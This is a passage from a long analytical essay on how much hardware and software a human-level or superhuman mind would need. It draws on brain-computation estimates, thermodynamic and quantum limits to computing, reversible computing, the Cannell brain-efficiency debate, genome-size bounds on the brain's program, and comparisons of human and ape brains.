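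The brain shows that a certain amount of computation is sufficient for human-level thought, provided that somebody finds the right software and that the conversion into operations per second is roughly correct. This counts against the claim that human-level AI would need impossibly large machines, since even Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second is now about the speed of one chip. But because the brain gives an upper limit on the computation needed, and not a minimum, it does not show that brain-scale hardware is indispensable. Minsky's view that an ordinary PC of 2007 was enough may be true, but synapse counts and studies of the retina provide no evidence either way.

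Measuring the brain is even less useful for estimating what a mind thousands of times more capable than a person would require, because there is no such mind to measure. Multiplying the hardware estimate for a human equivalent by 1,000 gives the hardware for a thousand times the processing, but one has to assume that the extra processing would produce the extra capability.

Christiano suggested that the brain could also set a minimum for the computing power needed. He expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. A much smaller machine could not match the brain at those tasks, however clever its program. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. Confirming it would require identifying such a task and proving that no method can do it with less computation.

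## What physics allows a small machine

The laws of physics limit how little matter and energy a given amount of computation could take, and measuring the brain cannot establish those limits. Physicists know several of them quite precisely, and computers and brains both operate far from them.

### The price of erasing a bit

A computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer has lost information, because 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that losing information always produces heat.

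Take a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1, and reset it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. But the laws of motion never merge two states of an isolated system into one, so the difference between them has to end up somewhere else, usually in the random jostling of nearby molecules. Physicists measure the number of possible states by entropy, which is k ln W for W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree). Going from two states to one lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T this means a heat of at least kT ln 2. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the sum is

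1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so at body temperature it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The brain probably erases far fewer bits than Landauer's limit would allow for the energy it uses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected that using the limit to estimate the brain's computation would give a figure much too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. The physicist Jess Riedel similarly said, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), that the nerves carrying a command to kick your leg use much more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message.

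Suppose the brain performs Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second and each one erases one bit. This would take at least 29 microwatts, so the brain uses about 700,000 times the minimum. A machine with a thousand times the brain's processing power would need at least 0.03 watts. One bit per operation is optimistic, since a computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases up to 16 bits. But even at 16 bits per operation, the minimum for the thousandfold machine is only about half a watt, a fortieth of what the brain uses.

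### One kilogram at the limit

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to speed or storage. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory that physics allows a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop".

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can compute. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. For a one-kilogram computer, Lloyd let E be all the energy in its mass, which by E = mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the energy among more processors does not change the total, because each one runs more slowly. He calculated the memory limit from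 the number of distinct states this energy could take in a volume of one litre, and got about 2 × 10^31 bits.

No buildable device comes near these figures, because the calculation assumes that the computer has converted its whole mass into energy. Its memory would then be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. He also assumed complete control over every particle. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, a machine the size of a laptop would have to expel the errors as heat at a rate of 4 × 10^26 watts, about the entire output of the Sun. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy remains in the mass of its atoms, and each bit uses many electrons for reliability.

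Lloyd's figure for ordinary solid matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and changed it 10^15 times per second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations per second, or 10^21 times what a thousand human-equivalents need on Kurzweil's figure. But if every operation erased a bit, the machine would give off more than a hundred times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Moving data in and out would also be slow, since reading just 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

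### Computers built from molecules

Designs for computers made of individually placed molecules fell between these limits and a silicon chip. The best known came from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Anders Sandberg used these designs in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a survey of how large and powerful a thinking machine could become. Hanson announced the survey to the Extropians list that December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999), ten months after Yudkowsky had posted his ladder of minds there.

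Drexler's memory design stores data on a chain of carbon atoms, where a hydrogen atom at a given position stands for one value and a fluorine atom for the other. Allowing room for the reading equipment, he estimated about 10 atoms per bit, which Sandberg converted to about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. DNA uses 32 atoms per bit, so this density is not far beyond what cells already achieve. In Drexler's mechanical processor, tiny rods slide past one another, and the position of one rod blocks or frees the next. Each step takes about a nanosecond, a billionth of a second.

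Moravec allowed 10^14 bytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits, for the memory of one mind. At Drexler's density, this would fit in a cube about a twentieth of a millimetre across, roughly the width of a fine hair. The memories of a thousand minds would fill a cube half a millimetre across, the size of a grain of sand. The processors, wiring and power supply would need more space, and nobody has built such a computer, but the estimate assumes ordinary atoms and chemical bonds rather than Lloyd's plasma.

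Speed is harder to get than storage. Above about 10^15 changes per second, the energy in each change exceeds the strength of a chemical bond and the machine starts to break up. Heat becomes a problem at lower speeds. Sandberg considered a molecular computer that stored only 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, far below Drexler's density, and switched every bit 10^15 times per second. At the Landauer limit, it would produce 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

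### Why a fast mind should be small

Sandberg's survey also contains an argument against very large machines. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The faster a machine's parts work, the longer they have to wait, in their own terms, for news from the other side. Sandberg measured this with a ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time for one step).

S is roughly the number of steps a part could complete while a signal crosses the machine. In the brain, signals travel at about 100 metres per second over 0.1 metres, and a neuron's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is 1. Sandberg's other values cover an enormous range:

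| System | Steps per crossing (S) |
|---|---|
| Microprocessor of 1999 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Drexler's mechanical computer | 0.01 |
| Human brain | 1 |
| The Internet | 3 |
| "Zeus", a solid computer somewhat larger than the Earth | 4 × 10^10 |

An Earth-sized computer with nanosecond parts would be in much the same position as Zeus. Light takes 42 milliseconds, or 42 million steps, to cross the planet's diameter. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later essay on the same subject, the average distance between two random points in a sphere is slightly more than its radius, so a typical message would take about 22 million steps. If each thought depends on an answer from elsewhere in the machine, the parts spend nearly all their time waiting.

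The same reasoning limits the size of a mind that has to act as a unit. The human mind does so over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind thinking at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before light delays slowed it down. A mind a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometres, and one a million times faster, like the AI that Kuipers imagined leaving alone for a weekend, within 30 metres. At a billion times human speed, the limit is 3 centimetres.

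The light-speed limit on communication causes difficulties for the superintelligence on Yudkowsky's ladder, which runs on a planetary network at thousands or millions of times human speed. At a million times human speed, a message travelling along the Earth's surface at the speed of light would seem to take about 19 hours to reach the far side of the world.

Large machines can work around the delays. People react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because small regions handle most perception and movement by themselves and the slower, higher levels step in only when needed. Sandberg thought a very large mind could work similarly, with many more levels. A planet full of computers also has far more total computing power than a grain of sand and would be better for work that divides into independent pieces, though it would resemble a civilisation more than one fast thinker.

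Cooling also favours small machines. The heat a solid machine produces grows with its volume, but the machine can lose heat only through its surface. By Sandberg's formula, a ball one millimetre in radius at 1,000 kelvin can radiate 170 watts per cubic centimetre of its volume, while a ball one metre in radius at the same temperature can radiate only 0.17.

### The human race on a milligram

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his 1999 remark that a milligram of matter could run the human race, but the limits above are enough to test it.

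Six billion people at 10^16 operations per second each come to 6 × 10^25 operations per second. If each operation erases one bit at room temperature, the heat is at least

6 × 10^25 × 2.9 × 10^-21 = 170,000 watts, or 170 kilowatts.

A milligram of diamond is a cube about two thirds of a millimetre across, with a surface of 2.6 square millimetres. To get rid of 170 kilowatts, it would have to shed about a thousand times as much heat per square millimetre as the Sun's surface does. Vaporising a milligram of carbon takes roughly 60 joules, so a cube doing the human race's computing would vaporise in less than a thousandth of a second.

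Running everyone more slowly would help. A good cooling system can remove about 100 watts from each square centimetre of a chip, which would be 2.6 watts for this cube. Six billion people could then think at about one 67,000th of normal speed, so a thought that takes a second now would take almost 19 hours. Alternatively, the cube could run about 90,000 people at full speed.

Memory is a worse problem, and running more slowly doesn't help. At Drexler's density, a milligram stores about 1.4 × 10^18 bits, or 30 megabytes per person. Moravec allowed 100 terabytes per person, over three million times as much. Even at one bit per atom, each person would get only about a gigabyte. The remark nearly holds only if a person needs very little storage. At Thomas Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits each, a milligram would hold 1.4 billion people, about a quarter of the 1999 population.

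Lloyd's ultimate limits would permit the machine Yudkowsky described. Scaled down to a milligram in a cubic millimetre, they give 5 × 10^44 operations per second and 2 × 10^25 bits, which exceeds the 5 × 10^24 bits that six billion people need at Moravec's allowance. But the milligram would be plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Yudkowsky's remark can be defended as a statement about what physics does not strictly forbid, but it fails for anything made of solid matter that erases a bit at every step.

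The failure hardly matters, though, for the claim about a small superhuman machine. With Moravec's generous allowance for memory, a milligram could store about 1,800 people. Thinking at normal speed at the Landauer limit, they would together give off about 0.05 watts, which a one-milligram cube could easily lose with ordinary cooling.

### Computing without erasing

The 170-kilowatt figure assumes that every operation erases a bit. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann suspected that every operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

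In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, proved that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information, which is called reversible computing. One way to do this is with Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged, and applying it a second time restores the starting state. A reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its workspace without erasing anything.

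So there is no minimum heat per operation. To cut the milligram computer's power from 170 kilowatts to 2.6 watts at full speed, it could erase no more than one bit in every 67,000 operations. In many reversible designs, the energy lost in each step is proportional to the speed, so running at half speed cuts the power to a quarter.

Some erasing is unavoidable in practice. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which loses information. A machine also usually can't undo what it has observed of an unpredictable outside world, so it must eventually clear those observations from memory. Reversible programs also need extra steps and storage. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, one of the few engineers working on the subject, described a "sweet spot" at which the energy saved just justifies the extra steps and storage,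 and expected it to shift as devices improve. He estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If the brain is 700,000 times less efficient than it could be, there is plenty of room for smaller and faster minds. Yudkowsky gave a similar figure in 2021, about a million. Jacob Cannell, who had criticised Byrnes's estimate for a single gaming PC, thought this was badly wrong. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argued that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be on 10 watts. If he is right, most of the possible hardware improvements would already be used up when the first human-level AI arrived, leaving little room for a sudden leap beyond human ability.

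Cannell assumed that a reliable switch uses up to 1 electronvolt per bit. This is about 50 times the Landauer minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts, at which a switch is nearly as likely to end up in the wrong state as the right one. He then treated a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass a bit along. For the brain's wiring, this comes to around 1 watt. He also assumed that each synapse does something like an 8-bit multiplication with a varying current, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to be precise enough. This adds 0.1 to 1 watt, bringing the total to within about a factor of ten of what the brain uses.

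Cannell thought the brain could be smaller, probably with a tenth of the radius, but would then overheat. At the same power, a brain that small would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation. He also thought the brain's slowness was a sensible use of limited energy, because moving data takes so much of it. About 1,000 graphics chips from 2021 could hold a brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once at the brain's speed, but each copy would use far more energy than a brain.

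A writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these energy requirements come from particular engineering methods. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy afterwards and has to lose only kT ln 2. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method takes about 6,000. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

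Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which don't recover their energy, and agreed that he should have said so every time. He considered reversible machines too speculative to matter soon. The qualification makes his claim much narrower, since it no longer concerns what physics allows.

Even the narrower claim was challenged on its model of wires. Cannell put the minimum energy for sending a bit along a wire at 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per millimetre. One entrant in a contest to check his figures analysed a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. A 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts along the cable, but the remaining signal could theoretically carry 160 billion bits per second. That is a loss of about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser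 had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's views to give a talk on them, but became much more sceptical and thought the model of wires was probably invalid. He still found many of the design trade-offs sensible.

Byrnes, another of the four winners, explained why real chips are still close to Cannell's minimum. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* notes that an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires waste hundreds of thousands of times more energy than necessary. Byrnes listed several devices that might close the gap, such as microscopic voltage converters and switches that work by physical contact. He thought some were sound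 in principle but did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also rejects the idea that brains are near the limits of physics, but on grounds of speed. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while neurons fire at most about 100 times. Even if one nerve signal took 1,000 transistor steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This calculation covers only sequential steps, and leaves out how many transistors must work at once and how much power they use. On power, Cannell estimated that brain-like hardware running a thousand times faster than the brain would need about 10 kilowatts, so hardware running 10,000 times faster would need about 100 kilowatts. That is a lot of heat for something the size of a head, but a small data centre could supply the power.

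Cannell's argument therefore weakens the claim that a superhuman machine could be microscopic much more than the claim that it need not be large. Even if he is entirely right about conventional hardware and nobody ever improves on the brain, a thousand brains' worth of processing would take 10 to 20 kilowatts and about 1.5 cubic metres (roughly the size of a large wardrobe), plus cooling.

Physics therefore allows far more computation than a brain performs, in far less space, but that computation would not necessarily be intelligent. In his limits, Lloyd counted changes of physical state whether or not they accomplish anything. He calculated that two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, and added that nobody should expect to do word processing on them. Sandberg left the limits of software out of his survey and warned that they might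 be harder to overcome than the physical ones.

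## Genes, apes and exceptional people

DNA provides one estimate of how much software a mind needs, because the inherited instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fertilised egg's genome. Mahoney and others on the mailing lists inferred that the core of intelligence is a fairly short program. Yudkowsky looked at apes, whose brains resemble ours but are about a third of the size, and at geniuses, whose brains are not much bigger than anyone else's. If small changes to a brain can make so much difference to intelligence, a better program might make a machine much smarter without much extra hardware.

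### How long is the brain's program?

In October 2006 a member of AGIRI's "singularity" list asked for the best argument that no singularity would happen this century. Another member offered an article from *Skeptic* magazine. According to Mahoney, the article assumed at least one line of code for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons, which would make the program too long for anyone to write. Mahoney replied that this was the wrong measure, because the brain's program can't be longer than the DNA that describes it.

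DNA is a chain of units of four kinds, so two bits can identify each unit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion units, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical.) At 40 characters per line, a program of that size would have about 19 million lines. That is roughly a five-thousandth of the article's hundred billion, a large enough difference to answer the article.

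Mahoney went further and guessed that the true figure was closer to 10^6 bits. That is 125 kilobytes, about as much text as a novella. He pointed out that many mutations have no effect, that the genome contains multiple copies of some genes, that about 98% of it doesn't code for proteins, and that most of the DNA serves parts of the body other than the brain. He didn't calculate how much each of these removes, but other figures make a rough calculation possible:

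| Step | Bits left |
|---|---|
| One copy of the genome | 6 × 10^9 |
| Remove the 98% that doesn't code for proteins | 1.2 × 10^8 |
| Keep 14,000 brain-specific genes out of 30,000 | 5.6 × 10^7 |
| Remove the spare spellings in the genetic code | 4.1 × 10^7 |
| Mahoney's estimate | 10^6 |

Both gene counts come from the lists in 2007, and 14,000 was the highest number Loosemore thought possible. The spare spellings exist because 64 three-letter "words" code for only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal.

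The result is still about 40 times Mahoney's estimate. For his estimate to hold, duplicate genes and mutations without effect would have to account for more than 97% of what is left, and he gave no evidence that they do. A million bits divided among 14,000 genes is 71 bits each, enough to specify about 16 amino acids, while most proteins have hundreds.

The largest reduction, which discards all the noncoding DNA, is also the least defensible, because it may discard the part of the program that matters most. The science writer Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), explains that much of the DNA outside the genes controls when and where cells use them. Some stretches make a distant gene more active and others make it less so. Such controls may be what makes a human brain different from an ape's. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, one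 phase of cell division in the cells that produce neurons lasts 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. Small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may help explain the size of the human brain.

Dynomight also suggests a better definition of the quantity Mahoney wanted, based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. For a genome, the equivalent would be the length of the shortest DNA that would still grow into a person with the same body and abilities. Nobody knows that length, but Dynomight guesses that one could remove between 75% and 98% of the DNA, and gives the result as 60 to 750 megabytes. Those figures count the two bits per unit twice. The correct range is 30 to 375 megabytes, or 2.4 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 bits, for the whole body and both copies of the genome. The bottom of that range is 240 times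 Mahoney's figure.

Kurzweil's estimates were in between. On Edge he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, after removing repeated sequences. In a 2007 talk he raised this to 50 to 100 million bytes, and said lossless compression could reach that size with some knowledge of the genome's structure. The best real compression programs shrink a single genome by only about 25%, to roughly 580 megabytes, unless they can refer to another human genome.

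Mahoney's number may be defensible, because much of the DNA that builds a neuron describes chemistry, such as the proteins that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. A programmer could replace all of that with a few lines of arithmetic, so the design that software must reproduce may be much shorter than the DNA. Kurzweil thought that the design of the cerebellum takes only tens of thousands of bytes. But the cerebellum is unusually repetitive, and nobody has made a similar count for the whole brain, so 10^6 bits is a guess, whereas the limit of 6 × 10^9 bits is well founded.

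### Rules instead of a wiring list

An adult brain contains far more information than its genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) puts a list of the brain's connections at 1.3 × 10^16 bits, about two million times what the DNA can hold. *Lost in translation* uses only one bit for each of 10^14 synapses, and the total is still more than 16,000 times what the DNA can hold.

A very small animal can inherit its whole wiring plan. The worm *C. elegans* has about 7,000 synapses, and *A critique of pure learning* notes that worms of the same inbred strain are wired in largely the same way. Nine bits can identify any one of the worm's 302 neurons, so listing both ends of all 7,000 connections takes only about 126,000 bits. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing connections instead of a list. Kurzweil described the rule for the cerebellum as repeating a small module,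 with four types of neuron, ten billion times with some random variation.

Computer scientists have tested whether a few rules can produce useful wiring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, framed the problem in terms of artificial neural networks. In such models, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reviews, a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated this way did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, although their connections could be compressed far more. The tasks were to tell whether a count was odd or even and to compare signals separated by a delay. Both are far simpler than everyday human tasks, but the results show that short instructions don't have to produce a poor network.

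Some people reject the genome bound because DNA does nothing without a cell to interpret it. In a discussion of *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one commenter compared DNA to the seed number from which a video game generates a whole landscape. Another replied that such a process can't create useful design from nothing. If a particular arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, one would have to try about 2^100 seeds, or 10^30, to find one that produces it. The reply is right about design. The egg cell does supply some information, but the genome also contains the instructions for making most of a cell's machinery. No limit on DNA applies to what an adult has learned, because that information comes from outside.

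### Is the cortex blank at birth?

Alan Grimes gave a more ambitious version of the argument on the "singularity" list in July 2007. He argued that the complexity of the whole organism has a fairly strict upper limit, because humans have only about 30,000 genes and, he supposed, about as many important regulatory sequences. He set the senses aside because they process each "frame" of information in a fixed time. This left a central algorithm, which he thought was a pattern matcher. He concluded that the cortex and several other large structures carry almost no inherited knowledge because they look regular.

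Grimes thought a workable algorithm for the cortex already existed and that the singularity could come by 2009. He called a forecast of 2012 ridiculously pessimistic. Mahoney asked when he could show a demonstration, and Grimes said six months after he somehow got ten million dollars.

A list member named Tom objected that people in every culture have brains with the same structure, so the genome must specify that structure somewhere. Grimes had conceded that the visual cortex has extra layers but thought they involved no genetic programming. Tom replied that if the layers develop wherever a person is born, they must be genetically programmed.

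The evidence supports Tom on inborn structure. *A critique of pure learning* argues that animals function well soon after birth mainly because of innate mechanisms, and Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of spiders, which can build webs with hardly any learning. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* points out that the same brain areas control the same muscles in different patients, and that damage to the same area usually causes a similar loss.

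Consistent maps don't rule out a common algorithm, however. If the nerves from the eyes always arrive at the back of the brain, a general learning method would turn that region into a visual area in everyone. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process images. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) still treated a single cortical algorithm as an open question in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*. Grimes may have been right that much of the cortex uses one method. But the cortex's regular appearance doesn't show that the method is simple, and a limit on the method's length doesn't help anyone find it. Tom made this point too, noting that biologists already had the complete information for building a human and still didn't understand much of it.

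### Code, data and the cables of a chess computer

In their April 2007 exchange about Blue Brain, Legg and Leitl agreed that most of a brain's complexity is in the data, not the code. They disagreed about how much of the data comes from the genes and whether a simulation has to take account of it. Legg asked why the nerve fibres from the eyes run only to three particular places in the brain, and why the cortex connects to some structures beneath it but not to their neighbours. He said he could list pages of such wiring, all of it inborn.

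Leitl didn't dispute the examples, but replied that genes do nothing on a scale of seconds and very little on a scale of minutes. Someone who copies an adult brain can simply record where the fibres go. Simulating the genes, the movement of cells and the chemical signals that guide growing fibres is necessary only when starting with a fertilised egg. He believed that Blue Brain, with quite a few extensions, was "in touching distance" of full adult cognition if somebody loaded the complete data onto suitable hardware, but nobody has ever had that data for a human brain.

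Legg and Leitl had two projects in mind. One was to copy an adult brain, which takes a simple program and petabytes of recorded wiring. The other was to grow a mind, which takes at most 775 megabytes of inherited instructions, plus the computation for development and years of experience. The 775-megabyte limit applies only to the second project, so it can't be combined with the speed of the first.

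Loosemore backed Leitl with an analogy. Suppose aliens discover several of IBM's chess-playing supercomputers. They map the power cables, the bundles of wire in each rack and the tracks on the circuit boards, and find that the machines are very similar. They might conclude that the factory workers who soldered the wires had built in the ability to play chess. But they would know nothing about what happens inside the chips or about the software, and so almost nothing about how the machines play. Loosemore thought 14,000 genes might be enough to describe the main wiring of one Blue Gene supercomputer and a little more.

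The analogy is a good warning against confusing a wiring diagram with an explanation, but it is less useful for estimating how much is inborn. Genes also determine how each neuron behaves and how its connections change with use, so aliens who could read the genome would have something like the design of the chips as well as the cables, but nothing the machine had learned. Unlike a computer, a brain stores much of what it learns by changing its wiring, so its hardware and software are harder to separate.

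### A chimpanzee's brain, three times over

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compared the growth of the human brain with the growth of computing power. Over about five million years, human ancestors' brains tripled in size relative to their bodies. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, also became twice as large as expected for a primate with a brain that size. Together, these changes amount to a sixfold increase. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows that much in 3.9 years. Yet he thought one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

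According to a later paper, *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the human brain is three times as large as a great ape's, and the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but 17% of a chimpanzee's. If the human neocortex is also three times as large, the human prefrontal cortex is about 5.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, close to Yudkowsky's six. The totals below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The cortex counts come from *The elephant brain in numbers* and, for humans, from *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

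| Species | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

An animal with more neurons isn't necessarily cleverer. Elephants have more than humans, but nearly all of theirs are in the cerebellum. Humans have only twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

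Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concluded that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasoned that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, into a human, the change should have taken much less time than it did.

Another explanation for the delay is a shortage of energy. Neurons use a lot of it, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that this limits the number an ape can support. Human ancestors may have had to overcome this limit before their brains could grow. The paper also finds that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and is remarkable mainly for its number of neurons. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports the view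 that this number might be the whole reason for our superior abilities. Yudkowsky himself accepted that the overall anatomy has hardly changed and that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

The number of neurons is unlikely to be the whole reason, though. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of cortical neuron counts, each of which found that some people had about twice as many as others. One study found a range of 7.2 to 14.4 billion. The lowest human count is slightly below the chimpanzee average, although the methods may not be exactly comparable. If a doubling explained the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, people at opposite ends of these ranges should differ about as much. *Human evolution* notes other differences, such as how much human neurons branch and how densely connection points cover the branches. So Yudkowsky was probably right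 that design contributed, but the evidence can't establish that it "almost certainly" accounts for most of the difference.

The genetic change was small compared with the genome. Dynomight puts the similarity between human and chimpanzee DNA at about 96%. The remaining 4% is 2.5 × 10^8 bits, or 31 megabytes, and most of it probably has nothing to do with the brain. This supports the idea that a small modification can matter greatly, but it doesn't show that the whole program is small, because the modification depends on everything that humans and chimpanzees share. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that AI had to reproduce the "vast store of complexity" that separates a human from an amoeba, and he explicitly rejected the idea that intelligence comes from one simple principle.

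### Von Neumann's brain

Yudkowsky also compared John von Neumann with the average person. Von Neumann was far more productive as a scientist, but there is no evidence that his brain was even twice as large. Yudkowsky cited a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. He inferred that factors other than brain size can greatly raise scientific productivity.

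Researchers have measured this correlation many times:

| Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Early studies of external head size | 0.19 |
| 24 studies using brain scans | 0.33 |
| 148 samples, more than 8,000 people | 0.24 |
| The same data, healthy adults only | 0.31 |
| The same data, healthy adults given the better tests | 0.39 |
| UK Biobank, 18,426 people | 0.28 |

The first two figures are from the history in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume*, and the others are from *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The largest analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), covers 86 studies and over 26,000 people. It confirms that the correlation is positive and suggests reasons why earlier estimates of its size differed.

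Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores associated with brain size, which is between 6% and 15% for the figures from brain scans. On the Biobank estimate, someone whose brain is larger than about 84% of other people's would score only about 4 IQ points above average. Men's brains are also larger than women's on average, but there is little or no difference in average intelligence.

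Size therefore explains little, but the rest isn't necessarily due to better algorithms. Health, education, motivation and errors in the tests also affect scores, and a scientific career depends on luck and on the value of earlier discoveries. A stronger reason for caution is Yudkowsky's 2002 argument that complicated inherited machinery has to be nearly universal in a species, because children inherit a random mixture of their parents' genes. If an eye needed five genes and each was present in only 20% of people, just one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. By this reasoning, von Neumann had the same basic design as everyone else, with many small differences in how well it worked. His case shows that adjusting a good design can matter a great deal, but it isn't an example of a new design.

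Yudkowsky also mentioned a chess game that Kasparov played over the Internet in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong players advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The voters had thousands of times his processing power, but majority voting is a very inefficient way to combine brains. The extra brains still helped somewhat, since the team played much better than its best individual members.

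None of these people had a small brain by the standards of this dispute. The range of cortical neuron counts suggests that a human mind can work with perhaps half the usual number, but this is far from showing that it could work with a thousandth.

### How much of the human lead is culture?

The comparison with apes has a more serious weakness. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no human brain could have done it alone. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and they pass on what they learn through speech and writing. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that the more of the human lead these advantages explain, the less of it can be due to better brains.

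His 2002 paper contains some of the best evidence for this reply. He wrote that modern humans had existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, and that knowledge had grown ever faster over that time while the brain stayed essentially the same. Someone born 50,000 years ago had about as much hardware and much the same inherited program as a modern engineer, but couldn't have built a radio. Nearly all the difference between them comes from what other people had already discovered.

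An animal needs a suitable brain to acquire culture, so culture can't explain everything. Yudkowsky imagined chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and doubted that they would understand linear algebra even after a million years. The experiment is impossible, but chimpanzees raised in human homes haven't learned to hold a conversation, although they had the same teachers as the children around them.

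If the human lead came mostly from crossing a threshold, such as being able to accumulate knowledge at all, further improvement in brains might not bring another gain as large. Yudkowsky answered that humans may have only just crossed that threshold. People can't copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, and an AI could do both. But he acknowledged that going from sharing no knowledge to sharing a little might be worth far more than going from a little to a lot. As evidence against this, he cited the printing press, which seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had. He admitted that the historical record can hardly confirm or refute such thresholds.

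The culture reply therefore means that the Moon landing can't be used to measure what a better brain design can do. Even so, a fairly small inherited change made cumulative culture possible. Nobody can calculate from this how much a comparable change to a machine would achieve, let alone derive a factor of a thousand.

### Short programs and large machines

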